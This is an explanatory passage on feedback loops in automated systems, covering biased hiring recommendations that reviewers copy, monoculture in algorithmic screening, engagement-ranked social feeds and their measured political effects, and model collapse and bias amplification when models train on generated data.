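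Xu and colleagues warn that repeated rounds of hiring could lock in one model's style. Applicants who use the employer's model would get more interviews, and others would copy them until that style took over. This would be what Pagan and colleagues describe as a strategic feedback loop, in which people change their recorded features to suit the system. The lock-in is a projection, because Xu and colleagues simulated only one round of screening and no applicant responded to the results. The advantage would also shrink as more applicants adopted the same model, since they would increasingly compete with each other. Those who still wrote their own résumés would be worse off than before.

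### Reviewers who follow the recommendation

Employers often answer concerns about biased software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. In one survey cited by the University of Washington, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reviewers correct biased recommendations or copy them.

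The researchers recruited 528 participants online in the United States and gave them four minutes per job to choose three of five applicants to interview. Two applicants were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with résumés of equal quality. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. In the remaining trials, participants therefore chose either two white applicants and one non-white applicant, or one white applicant and two non-white applicants.

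Participants first chose applicants without help. They then saw recommendations that the researchers had written to look like an AI system's. Some were neutral, some favoured one race about as often as real language models did in a separate test, and some favoured one race every time. The table shows how often participants chose more white applicants than others.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
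|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white applicants (about 75% of the time) | 75% | 70% |
| Always favour white applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favour the other group (about 75% of the time) | 25% | 23% |
| Always favour the other group | 9% | 14% |

With moderately biased recommendations, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. They resisted only the extreme bias, and did so slightly. Kyra Wilson, who led the study, said, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." In some conditions, the recommendations influenced even participants who rated them as poor.

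The four qualified applicants were equally good, so copying was easy to justify. A reviewer who uses a recommendation to break a tie doesn't choose a worse applicant, and the bias appears only across many decisions. So the experiment doesn't show that people would pass over a clearly better applicant. The participants also weren't professional recruiters, and nobody's job depended on their choices.

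The university also reports that bias fell by 13% when participants began with an implicit association test, a sorting task meant to reveal unconscious associations. This overstates the evidence, because although the order of the two tasks made a significant difference overall, none of the individual before-and-after comparisons was significant.

If reviewers mostly copy the model's recommendations, their decisions are a poor source of independent data. An employer might retrain its screening model on the applicants that reviewers approved, believing that these approvals reflected human judgement. If reviewers behaved as they did in the moderate condition, the approvals would closely match the model's own recommendations.

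### One vendor, 156 employers

Hiring data from real companies are rare. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of deployed screening algorithms across employers. Its data, obtained through the vendor pymetrics, cover 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

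Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model then recommends applicants who play like those employees. On average it recommends about 58% of applicants, and employers probably reject most of the rest without anyone looking at their applications.

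American regulators use a rough test for discrimination called the four-fifths rule. They may investigate when one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, provided the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions combined, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the test.

But pooling positions can hide large differences between them. If one position recommends 80% of white and 40% of Black applicants, and another of equal size does the opposite, the two groups' combined rates are identical. Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately. This choice has consequences for laws that require hiring audits. Of the positions with enough data, 10.6% failed the test for Black applicants and 5.3% failed it for Asian applicants. Those positions received 26% of all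 applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people.

These disparities arose even though the games contain no names or other obvious signs of race, and even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before using it. The disparities don't prove illegal discrimination, because the researchers couldn't tell how well the games predict job performance. Also, about 60% of applicants didn't report their race.

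### Rejected everywhere

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many employers using the same or similar algorithms. The main danger for applicants is that one bad result can hurt their chances with several employers. For example, pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them for any other position they apply for. In some cases, two employers used the same model, so a rejection from one guaranteed a rejection from the other.

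Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. Some people would be this unlucky even if every decision were independent, so Bommasani and colleagues calculated a chance baseline by multiplying together the rejection rates of the positions each person applied to. This gives how often ten different people, one per position, would all be rejected.

As a rough illustration, if every position rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, 0.418¹⁰ or about 0.02% of people would be rejected by all ten. The 4% is far above chance, but only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so it represents about 20 people. The evidence is stronger for shorter job searches. Of the nearly 36,000 people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected by all of them, compared with about 3% on the same rough calculation. The researchers' baseline uses each position's actual rejection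 rate, and the share of people rejected everywhere exceeded it for every number of applications they examined.

An excess over chance may arise because similar models repeat the same mistake about a person, or because that person is a weaker candidate for all the jobs. Comparing the results with the baseline can't distinguish these explanations, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality.

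In an earlier experiment, economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, and the rate of rejection by every company matched the chance baseline. Bommasani and colleagues take this as a sign that the excess is distinctive to screening by a single vendor. But the economists had designed the fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, which removed one of the main reasons for employers to agree. A fairer comparison would follow real applicants of varying ability through employers that don't share a vendor.

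Pymetrics didn't shut anyone out completely either. The researchers had it score 939 applicants with 495 of its models, and even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them. But when the researchers drew positions at random from those that similar applicants had tried, a person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection by all of them below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

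Language models may produce the same pattern even when employers buy them from different companies. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave ten openly available models pairs of invented applicants for 76 occupations. They tested each model before and after post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as they want. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other person. Ten models choosing by coin flip would exclude about 1% of applicants. The models excluded 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after.

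Most of that increase seems to have come from better judgement. After post-training, the models gave more weight to how well an applicant's skills and experience matched the job, and so agreed more often about who was the weaker candidate. But eight of the ten also became less favourable to older applicants. With qualifications held constant, exclusion averaged 20.1% for the older group and 14.5% for the younger one. An older applicant whom one model unfairly rejects is therefore likely to face the same bias at an employer that uses another model.

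Neither study shows a retraining loop. Similar models assessed the pymetrics applicants on the same game results, and the first rejection did not cause the second. The same people would have been rejected for the same positions if they had applied in a different order.

The way pymetrics builds its models could still create a feedback loop. An employer might hire mainly the people pymetrics recommends, and later use them as the example employees for a new model. The new model would learn to look for applicants like the ones the old model had recommended. Bommasani and colleagues did not examine whether any of the 156 employers had done this.

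## Recommendation systems that shape the behaviour they measure

Social media platforms get feedback much faster than employers do. A platform learns within seconds whether someone clicked on a post, and can use that information to decide what to show next. Recommendation systems, or recommenders, select and order posts, videos, products and search results. Much of their training data is people's reactions to earlier recommendations.

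### From prediction to click and back

Most large platforms rank content by predicted engagement, meaning clicks, replies, viewing time and other reactions they can measure. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. One round works roughly like this:

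1. The platform gathers posts that it could show a user.
2. A model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post.
3. The platform combines the predictions into a score and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.
4. The user scrolls through some of them and reacts to a few.
5. The platform records the reactions and retrains the model on them.

Recommendation systems use engagement as a proxy for what users value, much as chatbot developers use thumbs-up ratings. But clicks are an imperfect measure even of users' interest, for three reasons that are easy to confuse.

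Ranking is one way a recommendation system affects the clicks it measures. People tend to click on whatever comes first, so a high rank produces some of the clicks that seem to justify it. This is an outcome loop in Pagan and colleagues' classification, and it can occur even if no one's tastes change.

Recommendations can also change preferences. Someone who sees a lot of chess videos may come to like chess, and their clicks then accurately record an interest that the platform helped to create. This effect on individuals is hard to prove, because people also seek out what they already like. Milli and colleagues cite YouTube, whose recommendations many people blamed for leading viewers to extreme political videos. Later studies found that viewers often reached these videos through channel subscriptions and links from other sites.

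Finally, recommendations narrow the training data, which creates a model loop like the one in lending. If a music service never plays jazz to a user, it has no record of how that user would have reacted.

### Two equally good articles

Suppose a news site lists two equally interesting articles, A and B. Whichever is on top gets a click from 40% of visitors, and the one below gets a click from 20%. The site ranks the articles by their total clicks so far. By luck, A starts with 11 clicks and B with 10. On average, the counts then grow like this:

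| Visitors | Clicks on A | Clicks on B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 10 | 52% |
| 100 | 51 | 30 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 411 | 210 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 4,011 | 2,010 | 67% |

A's lead has grown from one click to 2,001. Its share levels off at two-thirds because B still gets some clicks from second place. If the site showed only the top article, B would stay at 10 clicks and A's share would approach 100%.

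The ranking can even keep a worse article on top. Suppose B is 50% more appealing than A, so that 60% of visitors would click on it in first place and 30% click on it in second. A still gets 40 clicks per 100 visitors to B's 30, so it stays first. The site gets 70 clicks per 100 visitors instead of the 80 it would get with B first. B can overtake A only if it is more than twice as appealing.

Hardt's watch-time model is more optimistic. Retraining eventually ranks videos by quality because a small change in a prediction has only a small effect. On the news site, by contrast, an article's clicks double as soon as it overtakes the other article.

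### Moving the first search result

The size of the position effect was a central issue in the competition case that led the European Commission to fine Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured the effect without Google's cooperation. They built a browser extension that rearranged search pages before people saw them, choosing an arrangement at random for each search. Over five months, 85 participants made about 57,000 clicks, nearly all of them on Google.

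Google's first result got 43% of clicks when it stayed in place and 24% when the extension swapped it with the second result. When it dropped two places, it lost more than half its clicks. On the 3% of searches where Google displayed a shopping box, the researchers also compared a page without ads and boxes to one that had them and showed the first result one place lower. The first result got 66% fewer clicks on the latter page.

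Under every arrangement, the first result got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all these rankings are close to stable points, so a search engine that ranked results only by clicks would barely change any of them. Quality mattered as well as position, since Google's usual first result attracted more clicks at the top than the second or third result did when moved there.

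The participants were people the researchers knew or contacted personally, but the Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a drop of two places. Position effects vary with the setting. *Performative Power* (2022) cites a study of search advertising where moving an ad from the second slot to the first raised its clicks by 21%, from about 2.3% to 2.8% of views.

These experiments measure how ranking affects clicks, the step that the urn model of policing had to assume. They don't show how a search engine uses those clicks when it retrains.

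### What Twitter's ranking selected

Milli and colleagues examined the opposite step, how past engagement affects what people see. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each. One set contained the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown the person, and the other contained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, with the tweets shown in random order.

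The differences below are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers normally vary. The tweets that the ranking selected expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17 SD). Participants liked the selected tweets slightly more overall (0.06 SD) but liked the political ones less (0.18 SD). Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so it was succeeding on its proxy while selecting political tweets that users liked less.

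This comparison measures amplification at one moment and doesn't track the same people over successive rounds. The algorithm also influences the chronological feed, because people follow accounts it has shown them, and those who tweet may learn to write what it promotes. If so, the comparison probably understates the ranking's long-term effect on what people see. It also doesn't show whether a bad feeling about one tweet lasts.

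### Three months on Facebook and Instagram

The largest experiments on lasting attitudes took place during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a feed with the newest posts first for three months. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, participants with the usual feed spent 73% more time on the platform than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the chronological feed cut time on the platform by about a fifth. On Facebook, it also reduced uncivil posts by 43% but increased posts from untrustworthy sources by 69%.

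Neither political knowledge nor affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards the opposing party, changed significantly.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the echo-chamber theory more directly in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. They gave 23,377 Facebook users either the normal feed or one that moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups further down. These sources supplied 54% of what the control group saw and 36% of what the treated group saw. After up to three months, none of eight measures of political attitudes had changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political ads for six weeks also had no detectable effect.

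In the experiment on like-minded posts, participants saw fewer of these posts but engaged with a larger share of those they did see. A recommender retrained on that data might predict more engagement with such posts and show more of them, undoing part of the change.

Several features of the studies limit what the null results mean:

- The participants' friends kept their usual feeds. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, notes that the algorithm could therefore still influence what reached people in the chronological group.
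- Facebook's algorithm changed during the experiment. Courthouse News describes a critique by Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues, who found that Meta introduced 63 emergency changes around the election and that these cut views of misinformation by at least 24%. The chronological feed was therefore competing with an unusually cautious algorithm.
- The participants had already used these platforms, in many cases for years. Switching off an algorithm can't reveal an influence that persists after it is gone.

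### Switching X's algorithm on and off

An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, gave that last possibility some support. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of these users, 4,965 completed the study. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

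| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD |
| Following conservative activists | +0.18 SD | −0.01 SD |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |

The first three effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. Gauthier and colleagues trace part of the difference to the accounts that people followed. The algorithm promoted conservative activists, some users followed them, and the activists' posts then appeared in those users' chronological feeds too. After the experiment, people who had switched to the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched.

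This is the closest field evidence on social feeds has come to showing a lasting loop. Recommendations changed which accounts users followed, and those follows changed what users would see later, even without the algorithm. No study has tested whether X's next model learned from those follows and recommended more accounts like them.

People had chosen their original feeds, which weakens the comparison. Those who had opted out of the algorithm may react differently to it for reasons the researchers couldn't measure. The feed data also came from the small share of participants who installed a browser extension.

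### Fewer hostile posts

Many accounts of polarisation assume a loop in which people engage with political posts they agree with, and the algorithm responds with more of the same. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski et al., 2024) sets out this hypothesis and tests whether the content itself affects people. The study, published in *Science* in 2025, used a language model to identify posts on X that expressed several kinds of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. A browser extension then moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others'.

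The experiment that reduced hostile posts had 727 participants. After a week, those who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those whose feeds were unchanged. In the parallel experiment with 529 people, seeing more hostile posts made feelings 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates were imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

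The results on engagement fit the loop hypothesis less well. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Changing the number of hostile political posts also had no significant effect on how much people used X. A ranking based on engagement could still amplify hostility by promoting political posts in general.

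### Watching more than one round

Researchers can rarely observe a recommender through repeated retraining. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) attributes this to platform restrictions, short observation periods and results that are hard to reproduce. In its simulation of online shopping, the feedback loop broadened the range of things each person bought but concentrated total demand on fewer products. Both can happen at once if, for example, shoppers try new categories but all buy the same bestseller in each.

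*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) found that the variety of what each person consumed fell over time in every dataset and with every recommender it tested. Its simulation assumed periodic retraining and a fixed chance that users accept a recommendation. The two simulations gave conflicting results on individual variety, so neither establishes what happens on a real platform.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which personalising a popularity ranking and rewarding engagement together increased both polarisation and the consumption of ideologically extreme material. Field evidence shows that the loop can also help. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes an intervention on a real recommender that produced new, informative data about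 users. The system used these data to correct its mistaken estimates of what users liked, an effect that a short test with a fixed model would have missed.

### Correcting the clicks

Position effects are the easiest of the three to correct. On the imaginary news site, the engineers could measure the effect by swapping the two articles for a small random share of visitors. They would find that either article gets twice as many clicks on top as below. They could then divide each article's clicks by the click rate of its place. Over 100 visits, A's 40 clicks in the top place and B's 20 in the lower place would both become 100, and A's advantage would disappear. If B were 50% more appealing, its 30 clicks would become 150 and it would move to the top.

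Randomisation shows some people a worse ranking. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept their swaps small, and early testers gave no sign of noticing them. A Bing experiment in the Commission's investigation had to stop after a week because the changes made the results noticeably worse. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues mention the alternative of comparing clicks on the same result under different past rankings, which requires a platform to have kept those records.

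Like the reweighting of police records, this correction can't help with an article that never appeared. Random exposure can fill that gap if it includes items from outside the usual selection. Neither method deals with changed preferences, because a person who has learned to like chess will click on chess wherever it appears.

### Asking people what they want

Platforms could also rank by stated preference, meaning what users say they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each participant wanted most from the roughly 20 they had judged. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. The share of political tweets attacking that side hardly changed. A variant did better by choosing the less hostile tweet when a user wanted two equally. However, half of the available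 tweets came from the engagement ranking, so a platform with a larger pool might get different results.

Other work has tested ways to collect stated preferences. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) re-ranked X feeds by values that users had endorsed in a questionnaire, then tested whether 141 participants could tell which feed reflected a given value. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had young adults design feeds for imaginary people and proposed using stated preferences alongside engagement. Years of recommendations may have shaped what people say they want, so surveys don't fully avoid the feedback loop.

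The longest test of alternative rankings ran for six months around the 2024 US election. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. Some promoted constructive posts or posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added reliable news. On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The 2020 experiment on like-minded posts could not have detected an effect that small.

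The alternatives cut daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and Reddit by 0.2 minutes but increased use of X by 0.32 minutes, so less polarising feeds need not reduce the time people spend on a platform. Participants reported slightly worse experiences (by 0.038 SD), and the alternatives had no significant effect on well-being or news knowledge.

Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a platform changed everyone's feed, because less polarised users would share calmer posts and people who write posts would adapt to what the ranking promotes. Their experiment couldn't measure either effect because people were still writing for the platforms' existing algorithms.

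## Generative models trained on generated data

A recommender can affect its next training set only after people click on something, whereas a generative model's output can itself become training data. Generative models produce text, images or other content that resembles their training data. Language models learn largely from text that developers collect from the web, where people now post a great deal of model-written text. Developers collect some of that text too, and it becomes synthetic data, meaning training data that a model generated.

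Researchers worry mostly about model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output gradually lose rare cases and variety. The same loop can also exaggerate whatever was already common, which is a form of bias amplification. These problems often occur together, but they have different causes and remedies.

### How rare words disappear

Suppose a language model learns only how often each word occurs. It learns from a text of 1,000 words, then writes 1,000 words at random with the same frequencies, and the next model learns only from this new text. A word that occurred once in the original has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being chosen at each position in the new text, so the chance that it never appears is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can produce it.

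Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how fast this happens. If a word occurred c times in the original text, its chance of surviving k generations is at least 1 − e^(−c/k). A more exact version of their formula gives these chances for a long text:

| Occurrences in the original | Survives 1 generation | Survives 10 | Survives 100 |
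|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 86% |

A word lasts for a time roughly proportional to how often it occurred. In a training set of trillions of words, common expressions last a very long time. A rare disease or a village custom may be mentioned only a handful of times, so the words for it would be lost much sooner.

### A bell curve that narrows

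The same thing happens to quantities such as height, which roughly follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. The curve is defined by its mean and its variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose a model fits a curve to 100 values by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those values most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. It tends to be slightly too small, because the values are closer to their own mean than to the true mean. For n values, it averages (n − 1)/n of the true variance, as Turgeman and Tirer (2026) note in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, so for 100 values it averages 99%.

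If each model learns only from 100 values that its predecessor generated, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation, so about 37% (0.99^100) is left after 100 generations. Most runs keep less than that, because a few runs with a large variance pull up the average. Half of them end up below about 13%.

Statisticians can correct the estimate by dividing by 99 instead of 100. The expected variance then stays at its original level, but the variance in each run still shrinks towards zero. This happens because chance moves the variance up or down by some percentage every generation, and a fall outweighs a rise of the same percentage. A 20% rise followed by a 20% fall, for instance, leaves 96% of the starting variance. Even with this correction, half of all runs have lost at least 64% of their variance after 100 generations.

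Suresh and colleagues show that the number of generations this takes grows in proportion to the sample size. With a million values per generation, the curve would take roughly a million generations to narrow as much. If sampling were the only source of error, this narrowing would pose little risk to large models.

### Church towers and jackrabbits

Real models make other errors too. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) list two in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. A model may be too simple to represent its data, and the training procedure may fit the model to the data imperfectly. More data doesn't remove either error. Their paper, published in *Nature*, made model collapse widely known.

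They started with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had the model continue each block for another 64. They trained the next model on the resulting synthetic dataset, which was as large as the original, and repeated the process.

The experiment measured performance by perplexity on real articles. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. With none of the original data kept, perplexity rose from 20 to 28 over the generations. With a random 10% of the original data mixed in each time, performance fell only slightly. The models that got original data also trained for ten passes instead of five, so the difference may not be due to the data alone.

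The text itself deteriorated more visibly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a garbled but relevant paragraph on architecture, while the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later models lost variety, mostly producing text that the first model would have rated as highly probable. They also introduced errors, in the form of some text that the first model would never have produced.

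Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. This probably contributed to the decline, because consistently favouring likely text removes unlikely text even when the sample is very large.

### When 60/40 becomes 100/0

Taori and Hashimoto (2022) explain in *Data Feedback Loops* why preferring the most likely answer amplifies bias. They imagine photographs of women who work in healthcare that don't show whether each woman is a nurse or a doctor. Suppose people have labelled 60% of the photographs "nurse" and 40% "doctor". A model that always gives the most likely answer labels every new photograph "nurse". If people post those labels online and the next model learns only from them, the split goes from 60/40 to 100/0 in one round.

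A model that labels a random 60% of people as nurses and the rest as doctors would keep the data's 60/40 split, but it would be right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. A model that labels everyone a nurse would be right 60% of the time. A developer who looks only at accuracy will choose the second model, even though its output contains no doctors.

Keeping the old labels delays this. Suppose the developer starts with 100 human-labelled photographs and adds 100 model-labelled ones each round. Nurses make up 80% of the labels after one round and 87% after two, and their share keeps rising towards 100%. If people label half of the new photographs, the share settles at 80%, although the model still labels every photograph it is given "nurse".

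Taori and Hashimoto proved a general limit. If training on any such dataset shifts a model's bias by at most δ from that of its data, the loop can never move it further from the original human data than

δ × (m + k) ÷ m,

where m is the number of new human-labelled examples per round and k is the number of model-labelled ones. For a δ of two percentage points, the limit is 4 points if people label half of the new examples, and 10 points if they label a fifth.

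Even reproducing the proportions doesn't protect variety. If each model learns only from a finite sample of its predecessor's labels, the 60/40 split between nurses and doctors drifts at random. Suresh and colleagues' analysis implies that it eventually reaches 100% nurses in 60% of runs and 100% doctors in the other 40%. The drift favours neither label, so the average over many runs stays at 60% nurses. Always choosing the most likely answer is worse because it favours the majority every time, rather than depending on chance.

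### Gender bias over 16 rounds

Taori and Hashimoto tested their theory on real images and text. In the gender test, a model labelled the people in photographs of various activities. For activities where 60% to 80% of the human labels were female (about 70% on average), the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds of feedback, this had risen to 95% when people labelled half of the new photographs, and to 97% when they labelled a fifth.

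Most of the increase, 20 points out of 25 or 27, therefore came from the first model, which exaggerated its data before any feedback. The feedback loop added the rest. Since δ was about 20 points, the theoretical limit was above 100%, so it offered no protection. In activities where most of the labels were male, the predictions became more male. An audit of the overall share of women could miss both changes if they cancelled out.

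The loop had little effect in a different test, where half of the images showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of images that the model labelled as dogs had grown by 0.3 percentage points when people supplied half of the new labels, and by 0.8 points when they supplied a fifth. The model had learned this task well and roughly reproduced the true proportions, although it was not designed to draw labels at random. Its accuracy also improved because the dataset was growing.

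For text, they trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to complete sentences, and the model generated 80% of the new examples. They compared beam search with nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the more probable words.

| Measure | Method | First model | After 13 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks per completion, a sign of repetitive text | Nucleus sampling | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Quotation marks per completion | Beam search | 2.5 | 5.7 |
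| Completions that a classifier rated toxic | Nucleus sampling | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Completions that a classifier rated toxic | Beam search | 14.5% | 11.5% |

The fall in toxicity also fits the theory. Of the human-written sentences, 23% were toxic, and the first model's text was already less toxic, so beam search amplified a difference that was desirable in this case.

Taori and Hashimoto also found that training the model for five times as long, so that it nearly memorised its data, cut the final number of quotation marks with beam search from 5.7 to 0.8. But the model's perplexity on new text rose from 32 to 599, which would make it useless for most purposes.

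None of these tests includes a series of models retrained on human data alone, so they can't fully separate the effect of feedback from the effect of repeated training. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), which tracks social biases in language models that write biographies, includes one.

### Throwing data away or keeping it

In the bell-curve example and in Shumailov and colleagues' main test, each generation discards all earlier training data. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that this is unrealistic because developers keep enlarging their datasets. Meta, for instance, trained the first version of its Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and the third on 15 trillion.

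In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared training models on new synthetic data alone with training them on the old and new data together. According to a summary by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, errors climbed steadily when the old data was replaced but levelled off when it was kept. The researchers also proved that, for simple linear models, errors stay below a fixed ceiling when data accumulates, however many generations follow.

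The bell curve example shows why. Suppose each generation adds 100 generated values to a pool that began with 100 real ones. The first generated batch makes up half of the pool, the next a third and the 99th only a hundredth, so random errors in later batches hardly move the fitted mean. The mean's expected squared error, in hundredths of the original variance, grows as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … and never exceeds 1.65. If each batch instead replaces all the earlier data, the error grows as 1 + 1 + 1 + … and, with the corrected variance, equals the original variance after 100 generations.

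Accumulation alone only limits the damage. If the original 100 values happened to be too high, no amount of generated data will correct the error, so later work adds fresh real data.

### How much human data is enough

Turgeman and Tirer studied a pool that receives a mixture of real and generated values, with no labels to tell them apart. They proved that the fitted curve approaches the true one if and only if a running total grows without limit. Each round adds to this total the real share of the new batch multiplied by that batch's share of the whole pool.

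If every batch is the same size, each new batch's share of the pool falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of rounds. With 1% real data in each batch, the total is about 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so even 1% is enough to eliminate the errors in the long run. The percentage of real data in each batch can even shrink over time, if it shrinks slowly enough. If it also falls as 1/t, the total stays finite and the errors never disappear.

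"In the long run" can mean a very long time, though. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, proved a similar result for a much wider range of models. After t rounds, the error is at most roughly proportional to

t^(−min(p, α)),

where α is the real share of each round's new data and p describes how fast the model would learn from real data alone. Suppose p is 0.5, a common value in statistics. If 25% of the new data is real, halving this limit takes 16 times as many rounds. If 10% is real, it takes 1,024 times as many. A company that retrains once a year would get little comfort from that guarantee. Above 50%, synthetic data doesn't slow the rate at all, and Turgeman and Tirer found the same threshold for the mean of a bell curve.

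In practice, a small share of real data may work better than these limits suggest. Wang and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text for 50 rounds. The variety of its output fell almost to zero with no real data, but with 10% real data, variety largely held up and perplexity kept improving.

This is better than the slight decline that Shumailov and colleagues found with their own 10%, and the difference in assumptions may explain it:

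| Experiment | What happened to older data | Real data in each round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues, main test | Discarded | None | Perplexity rose from 20 to 28 |
| Shumailov and colleagues, variant | Original data stayed available | A random 10% of the original | Slight decline |
| Gerstgrasser's comparison | Kept in full | None after the start | Errors levelled off |
| Wang and colleagues, no real data | The same model kept training | None | Variety collapsed |
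| Wang and colleagues, 10% real | The same model kept training | New text, never used before | Continued improvement |

New text adds information that a model lacks, while reused text can only reinforce what it learned from the original. But Wang and colleagues' model also kept its learned parameters from round to round, whereas developers often train a new model from scratch.

Fresh human data doesn't remove human bias. Wang and colleagues proved that if the real data are skewed the same way in every round of training, the models converge on that skew. This resembles Hardt's result that retraining settles on a stable signal whether or not it is fair. If developers improve their data collection over time, the models can lose the bias, but no faster than the data do.

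### Disagreements about the word "collapse"

Some researchers remain pessimistic about training on synthetic data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of it can cause collapse and that larger models are more prone to this. *How to Synthesize Text Data Without Model Collapse?* found that language models performed worse when a larger share of their initial training data was synthetic.

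Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight meanings of "model collapse" in 28 papers, including any loss of performance compared with real data, errors that grow forever, a loss of all variety, and the loss of rare cases alone. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser's team took the same graph as evidence that collapse had been avoided. A model can be worse than one trained purely on human data and still improve every round, so the warnings and the convergence proofs can both be right.

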